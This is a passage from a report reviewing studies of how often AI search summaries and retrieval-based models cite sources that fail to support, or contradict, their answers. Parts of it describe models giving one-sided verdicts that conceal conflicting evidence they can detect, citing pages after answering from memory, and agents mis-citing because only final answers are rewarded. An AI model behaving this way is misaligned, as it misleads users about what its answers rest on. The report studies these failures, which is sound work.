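A third audit produced an even lower support rate. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians. A public version of HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported.

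| Audit | Questions | Text used to judge a claim | Claims supported | Overviews fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all retrievable pages cited in the overview | 89% | 42% |
| Oumi | Hard factual questions | Only the passages Google's links pointed to | 67% | 39%, counting correct answers only |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | Pages cited for that particular statement | 47%, or 57% after correction | Not reported |

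The widely quoted figures of 11% and 56% aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of overviews. The failure rate per claim is 11% in Xu and colleagues' study and 33% in Oumi's. The failure rates per overview are almost the same, because Xu and colleagues extracted about 13 claims from each overview and Oumi only about three.

The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is that at least one is unsupported. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being supported, 86% of answers with three claims would be fully supported, but only 51% of answers with 13. A long answer can therefore look much less reliable than a short one whose individual claims are no better supported. These percentages are only a rough guide, because in practice unsupported claims cluster in the same answers.

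The remaining gap between 11% and 33% has several possible causes. Google probably has fewer good pages to cite for hard questions about obscure facts. Oumi also judged claims only against the linked passages, so a claim supported only elsewhere on the page would count as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used text outside those passages. Running one audit's questions through the other's method would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has done this.

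The contrast is greatest for health claims. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of them, their highest rate for any topic, but their sample included only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used questions averaging 44 words, many of them more like something said to a doctor than a search query. They also required support from a page cited for the specific statement, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted any page cited in the overview.

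HallOumi's strictness explains only part of the difference. When Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 statements by hand, they disagreed with HallOumi on 19, and in 16 of those they found support where HallOumi had not. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the overviews.

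In one example of an unsupported answer, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. Agnoli and colleagues didn't record whether any page advised against it, so the example can't be classed as a contradiction.

Their results also show that support from sources can be a poor guide to accuracy. Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. In Oumi's test, support and accuracy were somewhat related, with sources supporting about two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones.

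### Deep research, medicine and news

Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, along with ordinary AI search tools, on 303 questions. The results date from August 2025, so the products tested are now more than a year old.

| System | Relevant statements with no supporting source | Citations that support their statement |
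|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

More searching did not reliably produce better-supported answers. In the ordinary search modes of You.com and Perplexity, 23–47% of statements were unsupported, a much smaller share than in their deep-research modes.

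Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep-research reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate. Yet the judge classed only about seven statements per report as relevant to the question and found support for almost none of them. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements the judge classed as irrelevant. The 97.5% may therefore reflect how the judge decided relevance as much as the quality of Perplexity's sources. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also recorded support as yes or no, so their figures combine contradicted and unsupported statements.

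SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of medical answers, is often cited for even higher rates. Xu and colleagues summarise its result as 50–90% of statements not fully supported by the cited sources. "Not fully supported" fits whole responses better, since one unsupported statement is enough to make a response fail. If the range measures responses, it should be compared with the 58% of AI Overviews that had at least one failed claim, not with the 11% of individual claims that failed. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup showed that valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model retrieved documents first.

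News organisations have used human reviewers instead of AI judges. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information in 20% (EBU press release, 2025). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

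The 45% can't be compared with the 2.7% for AI Overviews, because a "significant issue" is much broader than a contradiction. The BBC/EBU's companion toolkit lists invented links, sources that readers can't easily check, and false claims about whether a source is available. An answer could have any of these faults and still state the right conclusion.

### Verdicts that hide disagreement

Sometimes the accurate verdict is that the sources conflict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Haoran Xu (2026) tested whether models give that verdict when it is an available answer. Xu gave the models claims with evidence already collected, and they could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting, or was insufficient.

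A panel of three models chose one side on 18.7% of 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting. Four newer models, tested individually, did so on 21.3–48.0% of the claims. The rates are probably higher in ordinary use, because the test prompt explained when to answer "conflicting", told the models not to reduce such cases to one side and gave three examples.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

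When Haoran Xu asked about the conflict in a new session, two of the models identified it in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Similarly, models in the snowballing experiments could identify their own false claims when asked about them separately. This suggests that models often detect the disagreement, or can detect it, but still leave it out of the verdict.

The models also chose a side at similar rates when the evidence was insufficient, so the problem isn't limited to conflicting sources. Searching again can help when evidence is missing, but it won't fix a verdict that doesn't reflect the evidence the model already has.

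These rates apply only to claims with conflicting evidence, which explains why they are much higher than the 1.4% labeled "ambiguous" in the AI Overviews audit. They also depend on the dataset's labels, and nobody has independently checked those for the conflicting category.

*DeepTRACE* includes a cruder measure. On 168 debate questions, it counts an answer as one-sided if all the statements that take a position are on the same side. The share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 deep research to 94.8% for Copilot. An answer can be one-sided because its sources all agree, so these figures don't show that the answers omitted disagreement among their sources.

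### Answers that contradict themselves

No audit described here measures how often a search summary's headline conflicts with its body. Xu and colleagues' method would miss such a conflict because it compares each claim with the sources, not with other claims. The closest measurements come from other kinds of text or compare two separate answers.

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) defines a self-contradiction as two contradictory sentences that a model generates in the same context. Its method samples two sentences for the same position in a text and checks whether they conflict. This helps detect claims the model is uncertain about, but only one of the two sentences would normally appear in the answer.

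*Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in finished long stories and found that their number rose roughly in proportion to length. If the same holds for search summaries, each should contain few contradictions because it is short. But stories have no sources and rarely open with a conclusion, so the comparison is loose.

Google's results page provides a closer parallel when it shows two answers to the same question. In April 2025, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, submitted 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy. On 322 pages, an AI Overview appeared together with a featured snippet, which is a passage that Google extracts from a web page. Human annotators compared the full answers, then only the parts that Google had highlighted:

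| Type of inconsistency | Full answers | Highlighted text only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers or times | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other, such as different conditions or levels of risk | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

As with claims and sources, outright contradiction was much rarer than the total suggests. It occurred only for yes-or-no questions, where 11.1% of the full-answer pairs were direct opposites. The higher rates for highlighted text suggest that the rest of an answer sometimes resolves an apparent conflict by supplying a condition or range that someone reading only the highlighted line would miss.

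### What the audits leave open about the opening verdict

Hu and colleagues came closest to isolating the verdict, since the highlighted text was nearly always the part most relevant to the question. But they compared that text with another box on the page, not with the overview's own sources. Oumi also judged the answer to the question separately from the other claims, but checked it against an answer key.

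Xu and colleagues compared claims with cited sources but gave the verdict the same weight as every other claim. If 100 overviews contained 13 claims each, a 2.7% rate would mean that about 35 of the 1,300 claims were contradicted. Those 35 could all be opening verdicts, in which case 35% of the verdicts would be contradicted, or they could all be minor details further down.

The sample also contained few yes-or-no answers. Only 562 of the 7,583 overviews, about 7%, answered queries that began with a word such as "is", "did" or "can". The published figures don't separate these overviews, so their contradiction rate might be higher or lower than 2.7%.

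These audits show that AI answers sometimes contradict the sources they cite. The audits that counted contradictions and unsupported claims separately found more unsupported claims. None of the audits varied the position of the verdict, so they can't show whether the same system would have contradicted its sources less often if it had written the verdict last.

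## Why a cited source may not support the answer

An answer can contradict its source no matter where the verdict appears. The model may answer from memory and attach a page afterwards, give its memory more weight than the text it retrieved, or follow one source when two disagree. The search step may return a page on the right topic that doesn't answer the question, and the product may choose links for reasons other than whether they support the answer. Premise 4, that answering first is a main cause of contradictions, is plausible only if these other causes leave a large share of contradictions unexplained.

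### Correct citations and faithful citations

The idea of citation faithfulness comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for retrieval-grounded answering.) They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document was among those the model retrieved.
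- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

Under this definition, an incorrect citation can never be faithful. Treating support and reliance as separate questions gives four combinations. The examples below answer the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with "Berlin":

| | The page supports the claim | The page doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
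| **The model relied on the page** | It reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites that page | It reads that Germany's parliament meets in Berlin, guesses that Berlin is the capital, and cites that page |
| **The model didn't rely on the page** | It already knows the answer and cites a page that agrees | It already knows the answer and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there |

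(The parliament example is invented, and the others come from Wallat and colleagues.)

The two answers in the left column look identical to a reader, but the difference between them matters when the model's memory is wrong. The model might answer "Bonn", the capital of West Germany, from memory and cite the page that names Berlin. The claim would contradict its source even though the right answer was in the model's input.

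Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered real users' questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document and asked again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase 57% of the time when the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else, and 12% when the document was random.

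The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That overstates the result, which measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation. The rates also seem to cover only the new answers that repeated the phrase, about two-thirds of the total.

### The planting probe and its control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. Their main version works as follows:

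1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers take four consecutive words from one sentence, choosing the four with the most characters. They add these words to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers the question again with the same prompt. The passage it originally cited is still there.
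4. The researchers find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original and check whether it now cites the doctored passage.

In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary.

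A raw count of such cases could be misleading, because the model might have cited the doctored passage anyway. The control therefore repeats the test without the planted words and subtracts the result:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

In the main version, the second term is zero by design. The model's answer to the original input did not cite the passage. Removing the four words restores that input, and the researchers' settings make the model give the same answer to the same input.

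The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Counting a citation anywhere in the new answer gives raw rates of 79–90% with planted words. Without them, the rate is 100%, because the researchers chose these passages for being cited, so the rate attributable to planting is negative. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11–20 points.

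The main version gave these results for the original Qwen model:

| Dataset | Source of passages | Citations that moved to the doctored passage | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia result as roughly one citation in seven. The combined rate for the three datasets is 12.9%, closer to one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower, so no single figure describes the model.

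These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+. Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, whether or not it repeated the planted phrase, but this difference explains only part of the gap. Even if all the answers that Wallat and colleagues left out counted as faithful, the Command R+ rate would still be roughly 36–40%. The two studies also used different models, prompts and search methods.

Training a model to answer correctly did not noticeably improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Their rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or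 more but could have missed a smaller one. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches.

An agent may cite the wrong passage because its reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is right, and a wrong citation does little or nothing to lower that reward.

### What a moved citation can't prove

The probe shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but not that the model wrote its answer from memory and looked for a source afterwards. In the Joker example, the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him both times, then chosen the citation by a cruder method the second time.

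Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are in it. They did not check by hand how often this reading fits. In the Joker example, the plot summary already mentioned the Joker, so adding "Heath Ledger plays the" makes it look a little like a source for the claim. The planted words always came at the end of a passage, so their position could explain some of the effect.

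The probe also does not test verdict-first answers. The prompt required a citation at the end of each sentence, so the model always wrote the claim before its citation, whether or not it had carefully read the passage first.

### Changing the fact in the sources

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, then asked the question again. If the passages say that a bridge opened in 1932 and the researchers change this to 1961, a model that still answers 1932 must be relying on its training.

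In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was 15.7%. Among the four larger models tested, 89–100% of answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

Those citations could not support the answers because Abbas and colleagues had removed the remembered value from every passage. They therefore knew why the answers contradicted their cited sources, which is the failure premise 4 tries to explain.

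How often this happens depends on how far the dates are moved. When they were moved by only 2–5 years, instead of the usual 18–40, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the largest. When they were moved by 120–200 years, the rates rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model seems more likely to reject a passage when its date is absurd. The small changes are probably a better guide to ordinary errors, but real conflicts between a model's memory and its sources may not resemble either the small or the large changes.

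The largest Qwen model often flagged the conflict. In 140 cases, its answer gave the changed value but also included the value learned in training and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these as answers from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%. For a reader, though, such an answer is much more useful than an unflagged contradiction.

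Standard automatic checkers, which estimate whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance on this test at identifying answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That doesn't fit their own result for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where none of the 35 cited passages contained the remembered value. The checker gave those answers a higher average support score (0.33) than answers taken from the passages (0.21), so it was also missing plain conflicts in the text.

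### The same gap when the verdict comes last

None of these tests varied where the verdict appeared. The models generally answered without writing out their reasoning first, so answering early could have contributed to the errors.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to reason through legal cases, name the law or precedent they relied on, and give the verdict last. The models named the right authority in 67–100% of responses. The researchers then kept the facts of each case, swapped the authority for an unrelated one and checked whether the verdict changed.

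In one comparison, models decided whether the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases violated Article 8, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Six models changed their verdict in 31–59% of cases. In another task, the models chose which legal rule a precedent stood for. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe", the choice changed in at most 22% of cases.

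An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither, and the text around "Doe v. Roe" may have been enough to identify the rule. Rewording the Article 8 question alone changed 14–23% of verdicts, so some of the changes had nothing to do with the law. With about 30 cases per comparison, the exact rates are uncertain. But a model can evidently name an authority that its verdict doesn't depend on, even when it reasons before giving the verdict.

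### When memory and retrieved text disagree

Current models usually answer according to the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each prompt included a sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director. In a second version, the model answered the question in an earlier turn, before the sentence appeared. A third version, used for 100 of the questions, told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

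| Model | Followed the document when it came with the question | Followed it after first giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The first column is closest to a search summary, because the retrieved text is in the model's input before it answers. The second resembles a chatbot that answers from memory, then searches when the user asks it to check. In the second case, having already answered makes the model more likely to contradict the document, as premise 4 would predict. But that model answered before it had the evidence, whereas a model writing a verdict-first search summary already has the evidence in its input.

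Instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document 100% of the time. A prompt that the user never sees can therefore strongly affect whether an answer matches its source.

A model's familiarity with a fact also affects whether it accepts contradicting evidence. After giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the contradicting sentence for 95.3% of the questions on the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.7% of those on the most-viewed.

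For facts that change or are open to dispute, changeability itself may matter more. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which accompanies a keynote at the ECIR information-retrieval conference, reports that a fact's changeability was the strongest and most consistent sign that retrieved text would fail to change a model's answer. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but the questions in that study were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

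If the keynote's result holds for search products, models are least likely to follow retrieved text on the questions where it is most needed. A model trained before Hulk Hogan died would have learned from decades of text that described him as alive, and this might have led it to give too little weight to a report of his death. Nothing published about that AI Overview shows whether this happened.

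### Outdated documents

A model's memory can also be right when the retrieved text is out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed for *Stale-Document Poisoning*. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after certain heart attacks, and US courts deferred to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, then added a document that supported the old answer.

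When the models were not told to trust the document, the old advice overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Newer models were vulnerable too. One outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, but were poor at detecting when a document no longer applied. Ahmed and colleagues also kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was current in one version and obsolete in the other, and the answers changed little. Once the researchers specified in the prompt when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on how the prompt presented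 the information.

An answer based on an outdated page will usually agree with that page, so the citation is accurate even though the answer is wrong. A reader would see a contradiction only if the answer also linked to a newer source.

### Conflicting sources and pages that miss the question

Researchers distinguish conflicts between documents from conflicts between a document and the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists both, along with a third kind in which the model's own knowledge is inconsistent and it gives different answers when a question is reworded. These conflicts interact, because memory can influence which document a model follows.

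In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), two Qwen models answered questions from a set of statements that included the current value of a fact. Replacing an unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact made both models less accurate, and whenever this turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had chosen the outdated value. The outdated values often matched common knowledge, while the updates were invented, so the models' training may have favored the outdated values, and real updates might be easier to accept.

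The language of a question can also bias a model's choice of source. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested models on conflicting evidence in two languages. The language of the question tended to bring up what the model had learned in that language, which caused the bias. Models did best when what they had learned was correct in both languages and worst when it was wrong in both.

Some systems don't resolve conflicts between old and new information. *STALE* (2026) examined software that stores facts about a user for an AI agent to look up later. When a new fact arrived, the software's top three matches included the fact it replaced 60.5% of the time, but the software marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in storage, and retrieving the new one didn't guarantee a correct answer.

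If an answer links to two sources that disagree, a one-sided verdict will contradict one of them, whether it comes at the start or the end. The answer would have to report the disagreement or explain why one source is better.

The search step can also find a page that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the answer, like the Facebook photographs of the Bob Marley museum. After some AI Overviews were widely mocked, Google (2024) blamed most errors on misread queries, misread nuances of language on web pages, and a lack of good information. Pages without the answer mainly lead to unsupported claims, which outnumbered contradicted ones in the large audit of AI Overviews. They can also lead to contradictions, as may happen when an answer presents last year's date from one page as this year's and another linked page gives a different date.

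Poor retrieval can also spoil an answer that the model would have got right. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on scientific questions that require combining several facts. On average, 6.7% of the answers that models got right from memory became wrong when they used retrieval. Proposed reasons include relying too heavily on the retrieved text and struggling to work from fragments.

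### Google's account of how it chooses links

In November 2026, Google published some details of how AI Overviews and its other AI search features choose their links, in a document called *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*, quotes the main steps:

1. **Search.** Google checks that the ranked results are relevant to the query and gives the model snippets from them.
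2. **Related searches.** The model may run further searches on different parts of the question.
3. **Grounding and corroboration.** The model writes the response using the results it found, then "cites and links to the pages that support the information in the response".
4. **Display.** Google chooses which supporting links to show and how to show them. It weighs relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources.

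These steps confirm that the search comes before the answer. The word "then" also suggests that citation follows writing. But citation could be a separate step after the whole response is finished, or the model could add a citation after each sentence.

In its account, Google doesn't say whether a page that corroborates a claim must be one the model used to write that claim. If it doesn't have to be, citations could be correct without being faithful. Google also doesn't say whether the model generates hidden reasoning before the visible response, or whether it writes the opening sentence before the rest. The account therefore doesn't establish whether AI Overviews generate the verdict first as well as display it first.

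The mention of snippets makes it more plausible that the model received only an extract from the Hall of Fame's website that didn't include Yo-Yo Ma's name. A reader who opened the link would then find a contradiction that was not in the model's input. This is a guess, because Google published its account months after the case and the system may have worked differently when it gave the answer.

A corroboration check that compared the answer with the full page should have caught the error, so either the check failed, it did not cover the full page, or the system did not yet have one.

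### How much of premise 4 survives

Memory overriding the sources probably doesn't explain most contradictions in AI Overviews either. Let $c$ be the share of claims on which a model's memory disagrees with the cited text, and $m$ the share of those disagreements in which memory wins. If the model always cites the text that disagrees with it, the share of all claims contradicted for this reason is

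$$c \times m$$

The large audit found that sources contradicted 2.7% of claims. When dates were changed slightly, the largest Qwen model followed its memory over the source 8.5% of the time. At that rate, memory would have to disagree with the sources on about 32% of claims to produce the audit's figure, which seems high. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to follow a contradicting sentence only 2.4% of the time, and at that rate memory couldn't account for all the contradictions even if it disagreed with the sources on every claim.

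This check is rough because AI Overviews draw on several long passages rather than one confident sentence, and because the 2.7% includes some accurate claims that the audit misclassified. It still allows for other causes, including sources that disagree, extracts that omit the relevant line, misread passages and answering too early.

No study cited here has measured what share of unsupported answers is due to answering too early, and the experiments on memory and citations don't rule it out as a cause. A model that had to copy the date from a passage before answering might have followed the passage more often.

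No direct evidence therefore shows that answering first is a main cause of these contradictions, though it could plausibly cause some of them. This is most likely when the model has all the relevant text but must work out what it implies. It is least likely when the model never received the relevant line, because changing the order of writing can't supply missing evidence.

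## Whether putting evidence first helps

Researchers have tested several evidence-first formats, along with systems that check an answer after drafting it. In these tests, citation quality improved more clearly than answer accuracy, and most of the tests changed more than the order of evidence and answer.

### Four designs for one question

Suppose someone asks whether Yo-Yo Ma is in the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The search step returns two passages: the Hall of Fame's list of inductees, which includes Ma, and a biography that never mentions the Hall. A developer could handle the question in four ways:

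| Design | Example prompt or pipeline | Premise it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then sources | "Answer yes or no in the first sentence. Then give your reasons and cite the passages." | None (this is the baseline) |
| Quotations, then verdict | "Copy out every line that bears on the question. If there are none, say so. Then answer from those lines." | 1 and 2 |
| Hidden reasoning, then a verdict-first display | "Before you reply, go through each passage and work out what it implies. Begin the reply with the answer." | 1 and 2, while the reader still sees the verdict first |
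| Draft, check, rewrite | One call to a model writes a draft, a checker compares each claim with its cited passage, and another call rewrites what survives | 3, and the contradictions in premise 4 whatever their cause |

With the second design, the model should copy the line with Ma's name, and a "No" directly below it would be an obvious mistake. The third design lets the model do the same work privately, but this helps only if the model actually goes through the passages.

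The fourth design checks the draft for the mistake after the model has written it. A checker that compares "There is no record of his induction" with the list should find a contradiction. If the draft cited the biography instead, a strict checker should still reject the claim as unsupported.

None of these designs can make up for a search step that misses the list, but the second prompt at least lets the model report that the passages are inconclusive.

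### Quoting before answering

Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes an early test of quote-first prompting. The company had Claude write multiple-choice questions about sections of a government document, then placed each section within a text of at least 70,000 tokens. Claude Instant 1.2, a small model of the time, answered the questions with and without an instruction to copy relevant quotes into a scratchpad first.

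Quotes helped in every direct comparison but slowed responses slightly. When the relevant section came at the end of the text, however, using the scratchpad together with worked examples could lower accuracy. The larger Claude 2's accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.1%, which eliminated 36% of its errors. The higher-scoring prompt also contained worked examples, so the gain can't be attributed to the quotes alone.

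Anthropic had removed the questions that Claude Instant got wrong when it saw only the right section, so the remaining errors came mostly from failing to find or use a passage in a long text, which quoting should help with. The test did not include a scratchpad of the same length without quotes, so some of the gain may have come from the extra writing.

Anthropic still recommends having Claude quote relevant passages from long documents before answering. Its older guide, *Long context window tips*, also told developers to have Claude answer only if it found relevant quotes. That condition would be useful for claims that something is absent from a document, which a model may make simply because it found nothing.

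A passage in quotation marks may not be a real quotation, though. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that mix free text with quotations. In technical subjects, fewer than 40% of the quotations exactly matched the source.

Their solution restricts which tokens the model can choose. When the model writes an opening bracket, it enters an extraction mode. Let $\ell_t(v)$ be the model's score for token $v$ at step $t$, and $F_t$ the set of tokens that would continue an exact passage from the retrieved documents. The software replaces the scores with

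$$\ell'_t(v) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(v) & \text{if } v \in F_t \text{ or } v \text{ is the closing bracket} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of $-\infty$ gives a token zero probability, so the model can only continue copying or close the bracket. Nearly all the quotations then matched the source, though the output was somewhat less fluent. The method constrains the wording of a quotation, but not when the model quotes or which passage it copies.

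### Selecting evidence in a separate step

Some systems make evidence selection a step of its own. In Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, the process has three stages:

1. The model picks out short spans of the source documents that are relevant to the question.
2. It groups the spans, with one group for each sentence of the answer.
3. It writes the answer one sentence at a time, using the next group of spans and the sentences it has already written.

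The spans behind each sentence become its citation. In a variant, the model plans and writes the sentences in a single step. Slobodkin and colleagues compared both versions with ALCE, a method that prompts a model to add citations as it writes. All three used Google's Gemini, and an automatic checker judged whether the citations supported each sentence:

| Task | Method | Sentences supported | Cited text per sentence | Sentences with no citation |
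|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to questions | ALCE | 49.8% | 2,153 tokens | 26.9% |
| | Attribute first | 78.7% | 65 tokens | 0% |
| | Attribute first, single-step variant | 89.3% | 48 tokens | 0% |
| Summaries of several documents | ALCE | 88.7% | 844 tokens | 3.4% |
| | Attribute first | 79.5% | 93 tokens | 0% |
| | Attribute first, single-step variant | 72.8% | 75 tokens | 1.5% |

Selecting evidence first greatly improved support for answers to questions but reduced it for summaries. Part of the gain came from giving every sentence a citation. If the scoring counted uncited sentences as failures, ALCE's citations supported about 68% of the sentences that had them. The more dependable benefit was much shorter citations, which cut the effort of checking facts by more than half.

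Later work has moved the evidence into the model's reasoning. *REFACT* (2026) describes training examples that must state a fact in tagged text, followed by a phrase such as "which tells me", before making any claim based on it. The model that writes these examples receives the correct supporting facts in advance, whereas a search product has to find them.

In *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model selects better evidence if it reasons first. They trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 620 examples, one to extract evidence immediately and the other to reason about the passages first. Both could extract up to 100 tokens, and the test covered only questions whose retrieved passages contained the answer.

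On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the extract contained the answer 70.8% of the time without reasoning and 75.2% with it. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several passages, the figures were 60.6% and 67.7%. Reasoning helped, but the extracts still lacked the answer in about a quarter to a third of cases.

Zhao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a system called EviOmni. To see whether an extract was good enough, they hid the passages and the reasoning and made the model answer from the extract alone. The model earned rewards for answers that matched the correct one, for short extracts and for following the required format. The table shows how often the 1.5-billion-parameter version gave exactly the right answer:

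| Test | No passages | Full passages | EviOmni's extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 13.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 29.1% | 57.0% | 56.8% |
| HotpotQA | 12.4% | 19.2% | 20.5% |

The extracts were 33 to 39 times shorter than the passages and worked about as well. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% on Natural Questions (NQ) with the full passages and 47.0% with the extracts. Using extracts saves computation, but these results aren't evidence that extraction makes answers more accurate.

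Without such training, replacing passages with extracts can make answers and citations worse. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Snippet, which gives the model extracts instead of full passages. Snippet did worse than plain prompting with all five models, by 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points for correct answers and 2.9 to 9.5 points for citation quality. The losses were often largest on questions that combined several facts. On MuSiQue, a hard set of such questions, Qwen2.5-14B answered 16.0% correctly with the full passages and 6.4% with the snippets. A line can look irrelevant until the model has read another passage, so early extraction may discard it.

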